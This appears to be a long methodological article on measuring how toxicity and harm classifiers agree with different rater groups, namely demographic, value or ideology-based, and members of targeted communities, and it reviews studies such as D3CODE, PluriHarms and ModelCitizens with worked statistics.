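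### Why a group average does not describe its members

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its individual members. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older raters each read the same ten comments and flag the ones they consider toxic:

| Comments flagged, out of 10 | Younger raters | Older raters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 |
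| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 | 20 | 30 |
| Average flagged | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Older raters flag more comments on average, but 80 of them can be matched one-to-one with 80 younger raters who flagged the same number. A randomly chosen older rater flags more than a randomly chosen younger one 48 percent of the time, fewer 28 percent of the time, and the same number otherwise.

Age group accounts for only 3.2 percent of the variance between raters in the number of comments flagged. The variance within each age group is 1.21. Each group's average is 0.2 away from the overall average of 4.5, which adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 1.25, and 0.04 ÷ 1.25 = 0.032. Effects in real data are often about this small. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues cite research on several language datasets in which raters' characteristics alone never explained as much as 10 percent of the variance in ratings.

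### Predicting individual ratings

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual toxicity ratings. The researchers used 111,780 ratings of 22,360 social media comments by 5,002 people in the United States. Their baseline was a neural network with a shared language model and a separate output layer for each rater. Each layer learned one person's rating habits from an average of about 17 ratings, and the researchers held out the remaining quarter for testing.

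The researchers then inserted a layer for each demographic group between the language model and the individual layers, so that all women, for example, shared one. They built separate versions for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. Extra layers can improve a network even when the groups are meaningless, so they also trained versions with raters shuffled randomly among groups of the same sizes.

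Using raters' real demographic groups did not significantly improve performance over the baseline or the shuffled groups. For men, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic labels, was 0.680 with the baseline, 0.677 with the gender layers and 0.676 with shuffled groups. For women, all three scores were between 0.622 and 0.624. The sample included only 23 non-binary raters, and the scores for this group varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

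In this test, demographic layers added nothing to a model already trained on some of each person's ratings, but demographics might still help predict the ratings of people who weren't in the training data. The researchers also tested only one attribute at a time, and they expected a larger effect on texts about the groups studied.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues addressed several of these gaps in the 2025 study. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on five tasks: judging the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The datasets contained 21,632 texts in total. The model received either the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with an ID number for the rater, or all of these. They repeated each main experiment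 30 times with different random seeds.

When the model was tested on new texts but with raters it had seen in training, adding demographics improved it slightly on all five tasks. Adding each rater's ID number improved it much more, and adding demographics to the ID gave almost no further improvement. When the model was tested on raters who were absent from the training data, demographics barely helped. For sentiment, the largest dataset, the model was trained on 1,036 people and tested on 297 others.

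To find out why demographics helped only with familiar raters, the researchers compared people who had a unique combination of the four attributes with people who shared a common one. The improvement came mainly from those with unique combinations. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does. The model could learn how she rates without learning anything about Asian women. The researchers acknowledge that people with rare combinations may instead have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly, but they consider the first explanation more likely because ID numbers helped so much.

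### Models that benefit from demographics

Other researchers have built models in which demographics seem to help. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* presents DEM-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. The gate uses the text, a learned code for the individual rater and codes for the rater's demographic attributes, so the model can use different experts for raters with different backgrounds.

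DEM-MoE had a lower average error on toxicity than all five other models for every demographic attribute. It also did best on most attributes for offensiveness and doctor-patient communication. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on chatbot safety, where demographics predicted ratings only weakly. DEM-MoE did best where raters disagreed often, demographics were informative, and the model had many ratings for each combination of attributes. The toxicity data had 213 ratings per combination, compared with 44 for politeness.

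These comparisons show that DEM-MoE is a good design, but not how much of its advantage comes from demographics. Jury learning, one of the models compared with it, also received demographics and a code for each rater, so something else must explain its worse results. In four of the five datasets, 85 to 92 percent of raters appeared in both the training and test data, so DEM-MoE could have learned their individual habits.

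Zhang and Çöltekin challenge the 2023 result using ratings from the same toxicity dataset and a second dataset on hate speech. Their method, socio-contrastive learning, turns each rater's attributes into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two raters' lists closer together when the raters give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. The attributes go beyond strict demographics to include political ideology and, for one dataset, the importance of religion.

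Zhang and Çöltekin's model reached an F1 of 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate output layer for each rater, similar to the 2023 baseline. On hate speech, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608. They argue that the earlier design failed because about 20 ratings per person are too few to train a separate layer for each, and because single attributes are less informative than combinations.

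The first criticism is plausible, but their own results suggest that demographics contribute much less than these gaps imply. The benefit varied with the language model that processed the text. With RoBERTa, a model that saw only the text scored 0.702 on hate speech and the socio-contrastive model scored 0.710, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The gap on toxicity was larger, at 0.613 against 0.645, but the text-only model had learned from majority labels and the socio-contrastive model from individual ones, which could account for some of the gap.

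Zhang and Çöltekin also tested on new texts instead of new raters. Nearly every rater in their hate speech test data had also labeled texts in the training data, and combining many attributes makes it easier for a model to recognize individuals. Their results could therefore have the same explanation that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found for their own.

Another approach is to use a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic axis, such as DiADEM, the neural network introduced in *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026). This could be useful because the best choice of attributes seems to vary. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found that combining demographic attributes improved predictions across four tasks, but that a single attribute sometimes worked best.

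### Why the results conflict

Different datasets are only part of the explanation, because studies using the same toxicity dataset also disagree. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that adding either demographics or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10 percent. With demographics, its model was off by 0.77 points on average, and adding rater IDs increased the error to 0.80. On the same dataset, adding IDs to demographics reduced jury learning's error from 0.81 to 0.61. Whether IDs help evidently depends on the model's design.

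The most useful comparison for deployment is between models tested on people they have never encountered. PERSEVAL, the framework by Lo and colleagues, keeps training raters and test raters separate. The table gives F1 scores on new texts for RoBERTa, which the researchers trained on each task, and for Llama 3.1 8B, which they only prompted:

| Dataset and task | RoBERTa, text only | RoBERTa with rater traits | Llama, text only | Llama with rater traits |
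|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, chatbot safety | 0.340 | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.298 |
| MHS, hate speech | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.593 | 0.515 |
| BREXIT, abusive language | 0.567 | 0.558 | 0.502 | 0.527 |
| EPIC, irony | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.484 |

Traits clearly improved the trained model's predictions on only one dataset, and they made Llama's predictions noticeably worse on two. BREXIT is weak evidence either way, because it has only six raters and its one trait is whether they belonged to the target or control group.

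In contrast to the improvement on DICES, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found almost no benefit from traits for new raters on chatbot safety, using data from the same source. But their model had already seen how other people rated the same conversations. When Lo and colleagues also allowed this, the benefit of traits shrank from 0.060 to 0.013. A few ratings from the test raters themselves were more useful than traits. For new conversations, they raised the score from 0.340 to 0.434 without any demographic information.

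*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) finds that demographics improve hate speech detection more when raters mostly agree on the training texts but disagree on the test texts, when there is plenty of training data, and when similar kinds of people appear in both sets. The paper also introduces a model that relies mainly on the text and uses demographics to adjust its answer when its prediction from the text is uncertain. The gains came mostly from texts that raters disagreed about and from predictions in which the model had little confidence.

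Studies also differ in whether they try to predict the judgments of groups or of individuals. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses only group membership and reports better toxicity detection for groups. A model can improve in this way and still predict individuals poorly, because personal differences tend to cancel out in an average.

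These studies suggest that demographics weakly predict how a person will rate, and that a handful of the person's own ratings usually predicts this better. The successes of DEM-MoE and socio-contrastive learning are not strong evidence against this, because both had access to earlier ratings from many of the people they were tested on.

### What weak prediction leaves open

Group scores are averages, which can differ even when group membership is a poor predictor of individual raters' answers. In the example with younger and older raters, guessing that everyone flags 4.5 comments gives an average squared error of 1.25. Guessing 4.3 for younger raters and 4.7 for older ones reduces it only to 1.21. A researcher could easily conclude from this small reduction that age is useless, even though the averages differ by 0.4 comments.

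For yes-or-no labels, the improvement can be zero. Younger raters call 43 percent of the comments toxic and older raters 47 percent. Without other information about a comment, the best guess is "not toxic" for both groups, so knowing a rater's age does not change the prediction. But a model that always answers "not toxic" would have a group score of 0.57 with younger raters and 0.53 with older ones.

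The difference between the averages is also easier to detect than one would expect from the prediction results. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1.21 ÷ 100 + 1.21 ÷ 100), or about 0.16 comments. The observed difference of 0.4 is more than two and a half times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether the difference matters depends on how much the model's errors harm the people concerned.

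Weak prediction is a much bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to fill a small group with simulated raters, by asking a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman over 60. The DEM-MoE paper tested this with four language models. The best one overall, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, came closer to people's ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and safety than a baseline that always guessed the average rating, but it did worse than the baseline on politeness and doctor-patient communication. The paper advises against using simulated ratings in place of human ones in tasks that depend on personal experience. An evaluator with too few raters in a group should recruit more or leave that group's score out.

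## Grouping raters by self-reported values or ideology

Demographic categories predict individual ratings weakly, probably in part because people of the same age, gender and race hold different beliefs. An evaluator can instead ask raters what they believe and group them by their answers. This requires a way to score the answers and a rule for dividing raters into groups by score.

### Measuring ideology and values

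*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) distinguishes values, morals, ideologies and stances, which researchers tend to conflate. Values are goods that a person pursues, such as freedom or equality. Morals are a society's shared judgments of right and wrong. An ideology organizes both into a stable system that a group shares, whereas a stance is a position on one target, such as border control, and varies more from person to person.

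The quickest way to measure ideology is to have raters place themselves on a single scale from very conservative to very liberal. Asking for party affiliation instead can give different results. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, used Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly raters' backgrounds were associated with their labels. For the label "speculation", V was 0.27 for ideology and 0.17 for party affiliation.

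A party label can also combine people who rate differently. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) reports chance-corrected agreement about offensive comments in two US datasets. Republican women agreed with one another more than Republican men did in both datasets (0.17 against 0.11, and 0.29 against 0.16). Among Democrats, women agreed less than men in the first dataset and more in the second. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that raters from one party behave the same way in every dataset.

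Attitude scales combine several questions on one subject, so a single misread question matters less. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured racist beliefs with five statements from the Modern Racism Scale. Raters scored their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. One statement, for example, says that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. Another expresses sympathy with minorities' anger, so the researchers reversed its score. For traditionalism, raters judged the importance of four principles, including obedience and honoring one's elders.

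The Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) covers a wider range of values. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, developed it with data from 25 populations. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that most psychology research has studied. Respondents mark from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them, and averaging the answers gives a score on each of six foundations:

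| Foundation | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate authorities and defense of traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination |

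One statement about Care is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." An older version of the questionnaire had five foundations, with one for fairness in place of Equality and Proportionality.

### From scores to groups

The simplest way to form groups is to choose a cut point. Sap and colleagues split their attitude scales at the mean in one analysis. A mean split can mislead when most scores lie at one end of the scale, as they did for racist beliefs in that study. Suppose ten raters score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4, 2.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.4. The mean is 1.9, so the last four form the "high" group, although two of them are below the scale's midpoint of 3. Cutting at the midpoint would make the label more accurate but leave only two people in the group. The mean also depends on who else took part, so the same rater could be in the high group in one study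 and the low group in another.

Dividing raters at any cut point discards gradations in their values or ideology. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), an analysis of polarization in toxicity and hate speech ratings, finds that the part of polarization attributable to raters' religiosity changes steadily from irreligious to very religious people. Dividing raters into two groups would reduce this trend to a single gap. Using several ordered groups would preserve more of the trend but leave fewer raters in each group.

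When a questionnaire produces several scores per person, the evaluator can use the k-means algorithm to sort raters into k clusters. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers, assigns each rater to the nearest one, and moves each center to the average of its members' scores. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The evaluator has to choose k, commonly with the elbow method, which tries increasing values and stops when another cluster no longer brings raters much closer to their centers. Raters in the same cluster have similar questionnaire answers, but they may not rate alike.

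K-means preserves combinations that a single cutoff would lose, such as high Care with low Authority. But it treats everyone in a cluster as the same, including people near its edge who have more in common with someone in the next cluster than with some members of their own. It can also group people by how readily they agree with statements. For example, if one rater scores 5 on Care and 4 on everything else, and another scores 3 on Care and 2 on everything else, k-means would probably separate them even though both score one point higher on Care than on the rest.

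In PluriHarms, their study of harm ratings, Li and colleagues dealt with this problem by subtracting each person's average answer from that person's scores on a survey of ten guiding values, such as power and benevolence. The two raters in the example would then have identical profiles. But this method also makes someone who cares deeply about every value indistinguishable from someone who cares little about any of them.

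### Beliefs and race in toxicity ratings

Sap and colleagues ran two studies to test whether raters' identities or beliefs were associated with their toxicity ratings. In the first, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearwords. No post fit more than one category. About 85 percent of the raters were white and 13 percent Black, and 59 percent were liberal and 29 percent conservative.

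The table shows how raters' characteristics were associated with their average offensiveness ratings. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Positive values mean that raters who scored higher on a characteristic, or Black raters, found the posts more offensive.

| Rater characteristic | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Posts with swearwords |
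|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | not significant | not significant |
| Conservatism | r = −0.37 | not significant | r = 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | r = −0.21 | not significant | r = 0.25 |
| Race (Black compared with white) | d = 0.30 | d = 0.14, not significant | not significant |

White and Black raters did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This is weak evidence that race makes no difference, because with only about 83 Black raters, the 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, which includes the difference found for anti-Black posts. Raters' beliefs predicted ratings of the AAE posts little better than race did. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist (r = 0.09), and the correlation with conservatism was 0.08, just short of significance.

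The second study used 571 posts and 173 raters, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. This time conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist (coefficients of 0.14 and 0.21). Traditionalism also predicted higher offensiveness ratings (0.14), while the estimate for racist beliefs (0.13) narrowly missed significance. Race again made no detectable difference. The AAE posts in this study could also contain swearwords or slurs. Conservatives in the first study objected more to swearing, so here they may have been reacting partly to vulgarity rather than dialect.

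The anti-Black posts provide much stronger evidence that beliefs matter. Based on squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variance in raters' average offensiveness scores for these posts, compared with about 1 percent for race. In the second study, racist beliefs again predicted lower offensiveness ratings for these posts.

Conservatives were more tolerant than liberals of anti-Black posts and less tolerant of swearing. In a test set that contained both kinds of content, these differences could cancel out in the group scores. An evaluator who groups raters by ideology should therefore report scores separately for each type of content.

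### Moral values in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, collected values and ratings from a much more varied pool. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions with at least 500 people each. All participants had to report that they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 40 items, including five harmless attention checks, for offensiveness on a five-point scale.

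The dataset contains 4,554 social media comments, each rated by at least three people per region. Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments because they were likely to cause disagreement. Another 40 percent mention a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest express moral sentiments. After rating, participants completed the MFQ-2. The researchers then applied k-means to the six scores and used the elbow method to settle on six moral clusters.

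The clusters are unevenly spread across the regions. The people in one cluster agreed most with the statements about all six foundations, and most of them live in the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa or Arab countries. The people in the smallest cluster agreed least with the statements about most foundations, and they are mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and East and Southeast Asia. Because these two clusters differ so much in overall agreement, k-means may partly have separated people by how they use a five-point scale.

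Davani and colleagues did not analyze categories specific to one region, such as caste, because they wanted to compare regions. They also did not ask about sexual orientation because they considered it too sensitive. An evaluator can therefore use D3CODE to compare how different moral clusters rated comments about gay people, but not to find out how gay raters rated them.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the same pool and attributed 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. Values could account for much of the individual variance, but their measured effects are small. A rater one point above the national average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the same difference on Purity added 0.05 points. Most of the variation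 between individuals must come from something else, which could include experience or a habit of giving high scores.

### Traits and harm ratings in PluriHarms

To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 62,612 requests to an AI assistant, then selected the 150 that raters would see, mostly borderline cases. The raters, all in the United States, scored each request from 0 to 100. Before rating, they answered questions about their moral foundations, guiding values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. These produced 21 scores, which the researchers combined into three broad factors:

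- power and authority, as opposed to concern for all people
- concern for others together with open-mindedness
- tradition and purity, as opposed to pleasure and stimulation

The researchers call the factors only weakly interpretable, which makes them awkward to use for grouping raters. A rater could hardly check whether a high score on the second factor described them fairly.

Raters gave higher harm ratings if they had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often. Male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own. Traits also affected ratings in combination. Political differences were larger when the analysis accounted for experience with online toxicity, and the factor for concern and open-mindedness had a stronger influence among more educated raters.

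Some traits affected which harms people took most seriously. Liberals gave more weight than conservatives to harm to children, even though their ratings were lower overall. Raters for whom religion was important gave more weight to sexual content, as did those who favored power and authority. White raters gave more weight than others to harm to children, although race had no effect on its own. All these effects were small, at most 0.036 standard deviations.

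The 2.3 percent of variance that traits explained in PluriHarms is not directly comparable to the 26 percent that racist beliefs explained in the study by Sap and colleagues. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of five similar posts, which removes the differences between posts, whereas PluriHarms analyzed individual ratings of very different requests. Still, PluriHarms offers limited support for grouping by values, because the strongest predictors among its raters' traits were experience of toxicity and social media use.

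### The case for grouping by values

A value can be a rater's reason for a rating in a way that age or race can't. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, analyzed raters' comments. Comments expressing Care, Equality or Purity were associated with higher harm ratings, and those expressing Care or Purity were also associated with lower agreement between raters. Knowing that a model's judgments differ from those of people who emphasize Purity gives a developer some idea of what the dispute is about, unlike knowing that they differ from those of people over 60.

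Raters can also reconsider their values and respond differently to the same statements, so an evaluator who reuses a rater pool years later should ask the questions again. Members of a value group have at least endorsed the statements that define it, whereas someone placed in a demographic group may share none of the opinions attributed to it.

A question about values can be too close to the rating it is meant to explain. One of the scales used by Sap and colleagues includes the statement "Offensive language is harmful to minorities." As expected, raters who scored higher on this scale found anti-Black posts more offensive (r = 0.45). Value profiles are even closer to the ratings, since they describe the values that seem to explain a rater's past ratings. General questions about Care or Authority avoid this circularity but predict ratings less well.

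### Objections to value questionnaires

Comparing questionnaire scores across countries requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same values would give the same answers wherever they live. Evidence that the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire meets this requirement is mixed. Iurino and Saucier (2018), in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*, could not confirm its five-part structure. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for that structure in 30 societies, although individual questions related to the foundations differently in WEIRD and other cultures.

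The MFQ-2 seems to be an improvement. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such questionnaires, reports that it performed better in 19 countries. It still needs checking in each new setting, and Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, set out a plan to test a German version because no validated one existed. Some foundations are harder to measure than others. In *The immorality of too much money*, a study of 20 nations, the internal consistency of answers in Argentina was 0.86 for Care but 0.68 for Purity, where 1 is perfect.

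An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by comparing raters only within the same country, for example those above the national average on Care with those below it. The 2023 analysis by Davani and colleagues supports this approach, because a person's deviation from the national average predicted ratings. The national average had a larger effect, at 0.27, but the estimate was too uncertain to be significant. People in the same country can also interpret a questionnaire differently. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, could not show that a 20-question version of the older questionnaire worked the same way for men and women.

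Task order can also affect the answers. In D3CODE and in the first study by Sap and colleagues, raters answered the questions about values or attitudes after rating. Someone who has just called 20 comments offensive may agree more strongly that people should avoid hurting others, in order to seem consistent. That would make values look more predictive of ratings than they are.

Asking the value questions before labeling solves this problem. PluriHarms asked them first, and *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) had raters complete the MFQ-2 and a conservatism scale before they labeled its Brazilian Instagram data. But answering questions about racism could make people look for it in the posts that follow. Asking the questions and collecting the labels in separate sessions, some days apart, would reduce both effects. If that is impractical, an evaluator can randomize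 the order and check whether it changes the results.

Values also overlap with region, religion and politics, so a group defined by values could contain mostly the same people as a regional, religious or political group. In PluriHarms, conservatives placed more importance on religion (correlation 0.45). *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes a repeated finding that progressives put Care and Equality first while conservatives consider all six foundations important. A cluster of people who agree with every foundation may therefore contain many conservatives.

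The overlap is partial, since a correlation of 0.45 means the two measures share about 20 percent of their variance. An evaluator can test whether values add any information by comparing moral clusters within one region or religion. Some overlap is also expected if culture influences ratings through values. Davani and colleagues found in 2023 that differences in Care and Purity statistically accounted for part of the differences between regions, though a single survey can't establish cause and effect. Region remains a serious alternative, because regional groups generally rated more distinctively than moral clusters in D3CODE.

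### Whether a prejudiced viewpoint should count as a group

Scales for racist beliefs raise a harder problem, because if high scorers are treated as a group, improving the worst-group score could mean satisfying them. Suppose raters judge 100 anti-Black posts, and each group's score is the share of posts on which the model agrees with that group. Low scorers on racist beliefs call 90 posts offensive, and high scorers call only 40 of those 90 offensive. A model that flags all 90 scores 1.00 with low scorers and 0.50 with high scorers. If the developer changes the model to flag only 65 of those posts, including the 40 that both groups call offensive, both scores become 0.75. The worst-group score has improved, but the model now misses 25 anti-Black posts that it used to flag.

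Removing high scorers from the data would prevent this, but it would also hide whose judgments a model reflects. Sap and colleagues compared the high and low scorers with Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of high scorers and at 0.17 with those of low scorers. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers describe the analysis as a pilot. If the difference holds up, it is a reason for concern about the detector, and an evaluator could find it only by comparing the detector with each group separately.

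A better solution is to report a prejudiced group's score without treating a low score as a problem to fix. The group should not count toward the worst-group score when the purpose is to find harm. If the purpose is to describe the range of public opinion, its members should count in proportion to their share of the population, because leaving them out would misrepresent what people think. Neither use implies that the developer should adopt the group's views. D3CODE similarly states that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive does not by itself justify a different moderation policy for that group.

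This lets the evaluator decide which viewpoints are prejudiced, and a careless evaluator could use it to dismiss all conservatives. In the study by Sap and colleagues, conservatism and racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70, so about half of the variance in one is not explained by the other. Someone can also score high on racist beliefs without feeling any hostility toward minorities, for example by wrongly believing that discrimination has ended. The evaluator should therefore exclude a group only for specific beliefs about other people's standing, give the reason before computing any scores, and publish the group's score so that readers can disagree with the exclusion.

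It also helps to ask how the disputed decisions affect the raters themselves. Conservatives have a much stronger complaint about how a model treats them if it deletes their own harmless posts than if they object only because it removed an insult to someone else. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from agreement scores alone and has to look at the disputed posts.

The same problem can arise with values that nobody would label as prejudice. Davani and colleagues warned in 2023 that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with equity for marginalized groups in that society. For example, most raters in a region or moral cluster might see nothing wrong with a joke about a lower caste. A model would then score better with that group for letting the joke through. To discover that members of the caste object, an evaluator would have to know which raters belong to it.

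## Grouping raters by membership in the community the content targets

Raters grouped by age or values stay in the same group for the whole test, but membership in the targeted community changes from post to post. A Muslim man, for example, is a member for a post about Muslims and a non-member for one about women. The evaluator therefore has to group ratings instead of people.

### How to score members and non-members

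The first step is to identify which community each post is about. The evaluator then recruits members and non-members of each community, gives every post to some of both, and scores the model against the two sets of ratings. For a community c, let a(r, c) be rater r's agreement with the model on posts about c alone:

member score = mean of a(r, c) over raters who belong to c

non-member score = mean of a(r, c) over raters who do not belong to c

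In a test that covers eight communities, one person might contribute to the member score for two and the non-member score for the other six.

Members and non-members should label the same posts. If members saw mostly veiled insults and non-members saw mostly open slurs, the model could score lower against members' labels because their posts were harder. Comparing members with non-members of one community is also safer than comparing the member scores of two communities, because those scores come from different posts.

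In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this design. They recruited a pool of African American raters, a pool of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. An ordinary crowd used as the control would have included some African American and LGBTQ raters, which would have blurred the comparison.

### Errors in the target label

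If a post is labeled with the wrong target community, its ratings can be counted in the wrong group. Suppose a model agrees with members on 60 percent of posts and with non-members on 80 percent. If one in five posts labeled as being about Muslims is really about another group, Muslim raters are counted as members for those posts when they are actually non-members. The measured agreement with members becomes 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. It shrinks further if some raters counted as non-members belong to the group those posts are really about.

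Software that identifies the targets can make errors on this scale. Gupta and colleagues trained a detector to infer which of four racial groups a post was about. It matched human labels in 83 percent of cases overall, but 39 percent of the cases it assigned to white people were about another group. An evaluator who relied on it would therefore often count white raters as members of the targeted community for posts about Black people. When the researchers used detected targets instead of human labels, their toxicity model's macro-F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.59.

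Even a human reader cannot always tell which group a post targets. *ModelCitizens* lists one post as being about Asian people, but its only recommendation is "to keep them from coming here in the first place". The post names no group, so its text gives no more reason to treat Asian raters as members of the targeted group than Mexican raters.

### Finding enough members

Members are scarce in most general pools of raters. Gupta and colleagues counted ratings in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a public collection of social media posts, by the race of the rater and of the target:

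| Posts about | Asian raters | Black raters | Latino raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 621 | 721 | 551 | 5,501 |
| Black people | 1,560 | 2,292 | 1,654 | 18,545 |
| Latino people | 638 | 961 | 700 | 6,657 |
| White people | 711 | 1,086 | 706 | 7,825 |

Only 621 of these 50,729 ratings, or 1.2 percent, come from Asian raters judging posts about Asian people. White raters supplied almost nine times as many ratings of posts about Asian people. The researchers set aside a fifth of the posts for testing, so the test set has only about 124 ratings by Asian raters of posts about Asian people. They left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups because some combinations of rater and target had too few ratings.

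The shortage is worse for some religions. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) report in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* that the same corpus has only 56 Muslim raters, or 0.7 percent of those who answered the question about religion. Yet Muslims make up 38 percent of its religious targets. If three or four raters drawn at random from this pool labeled a post about Muslims, the chance that at least one of them was Muslim would be between 2 and 3 percent.

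Gupta and colleagues designed their toxicity model, SAJ-MTL, to cope with sparse data. A separate component for every combination of rater group and target group would require 16 components, several with very little data. SAJ-MTL instead has one component for each of the four rater groups and one for each of the four target groups, and adds their outputs. It can therefore use all 3,530 ratings by Asian raters to help predict how they judge posts about Asian people. With human-labeled targets, its macro-F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the rater's group as extra text.

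The researchers evaluated the models only on ratings where the rater belonged to the group the post targeted. White raters judging posts about white people account for 68 percent of such ratings in the corpus, so a simple average would mostly measure agreement with them. Macro-F1 avoids this by giving each group equal weight. Sharing data across groups improves predictions, but a member score still requires ratings from members.

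### The ModelCitizens dataset

*ModelCitizens* collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts from 828 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Three members of the targeted community and three non-members rated each post. The posts come from Toxigen, a dataset of machine-written statements about 13 groups. The researchers kept the eight groups that they considered most likely to face online hate in North America and that were well represented on Prolific: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women.

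The researchers started with 2,520 Toxigen posts, balanced between toxic and harmless. They had a language model write a hostile and a benign conversation around each post, then kept the 4,302 versions that members of the targeted communities judged realistic.

Raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the target group, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. Members were judging the effect on their own community, while non-members were predicting the effect on other people. The ratings alone can't show whether a non-member who disagrees with members has a different standard for toxicity or has the same standard but misjudges how the community would react.

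Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Overall, non-members more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members recognized. The two kinds of disagreement were more balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Adding a conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six communities.

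The researchers then tested ten systems, all from 2025 or earlier, on 669 posts, treating members' ratings as correct. Accuracy ranged from 58.6 percent for Perspective API to 69.7 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini. The three dedicated toxicity detectors averaged 63.6 percent. These results are poor because about 40 percent of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a system that never flagged anything would be right about 60 percent of the time.

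The table shows accuracy for the three detectors, o4-mini and LlamaCitizen, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained on members' ratings:

| Community | Perspective API | OpenAI Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | o4-mini | LlamaCitizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 63.3% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| Black | 50.7% | 53.5% | 63.4% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Jewish | 52.4% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
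| Latino | 63.2% | 63.2% | 60.3% | 58.8% | 67.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | 56.1% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 62.1% | 71.2% |
| Mexican | 56.3% | 56.3% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 79.3% |
| Muslim | 57.3% | 64.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| Women | 69.2% | 73.8% | 76.6% | 73.8% | 85.0% |

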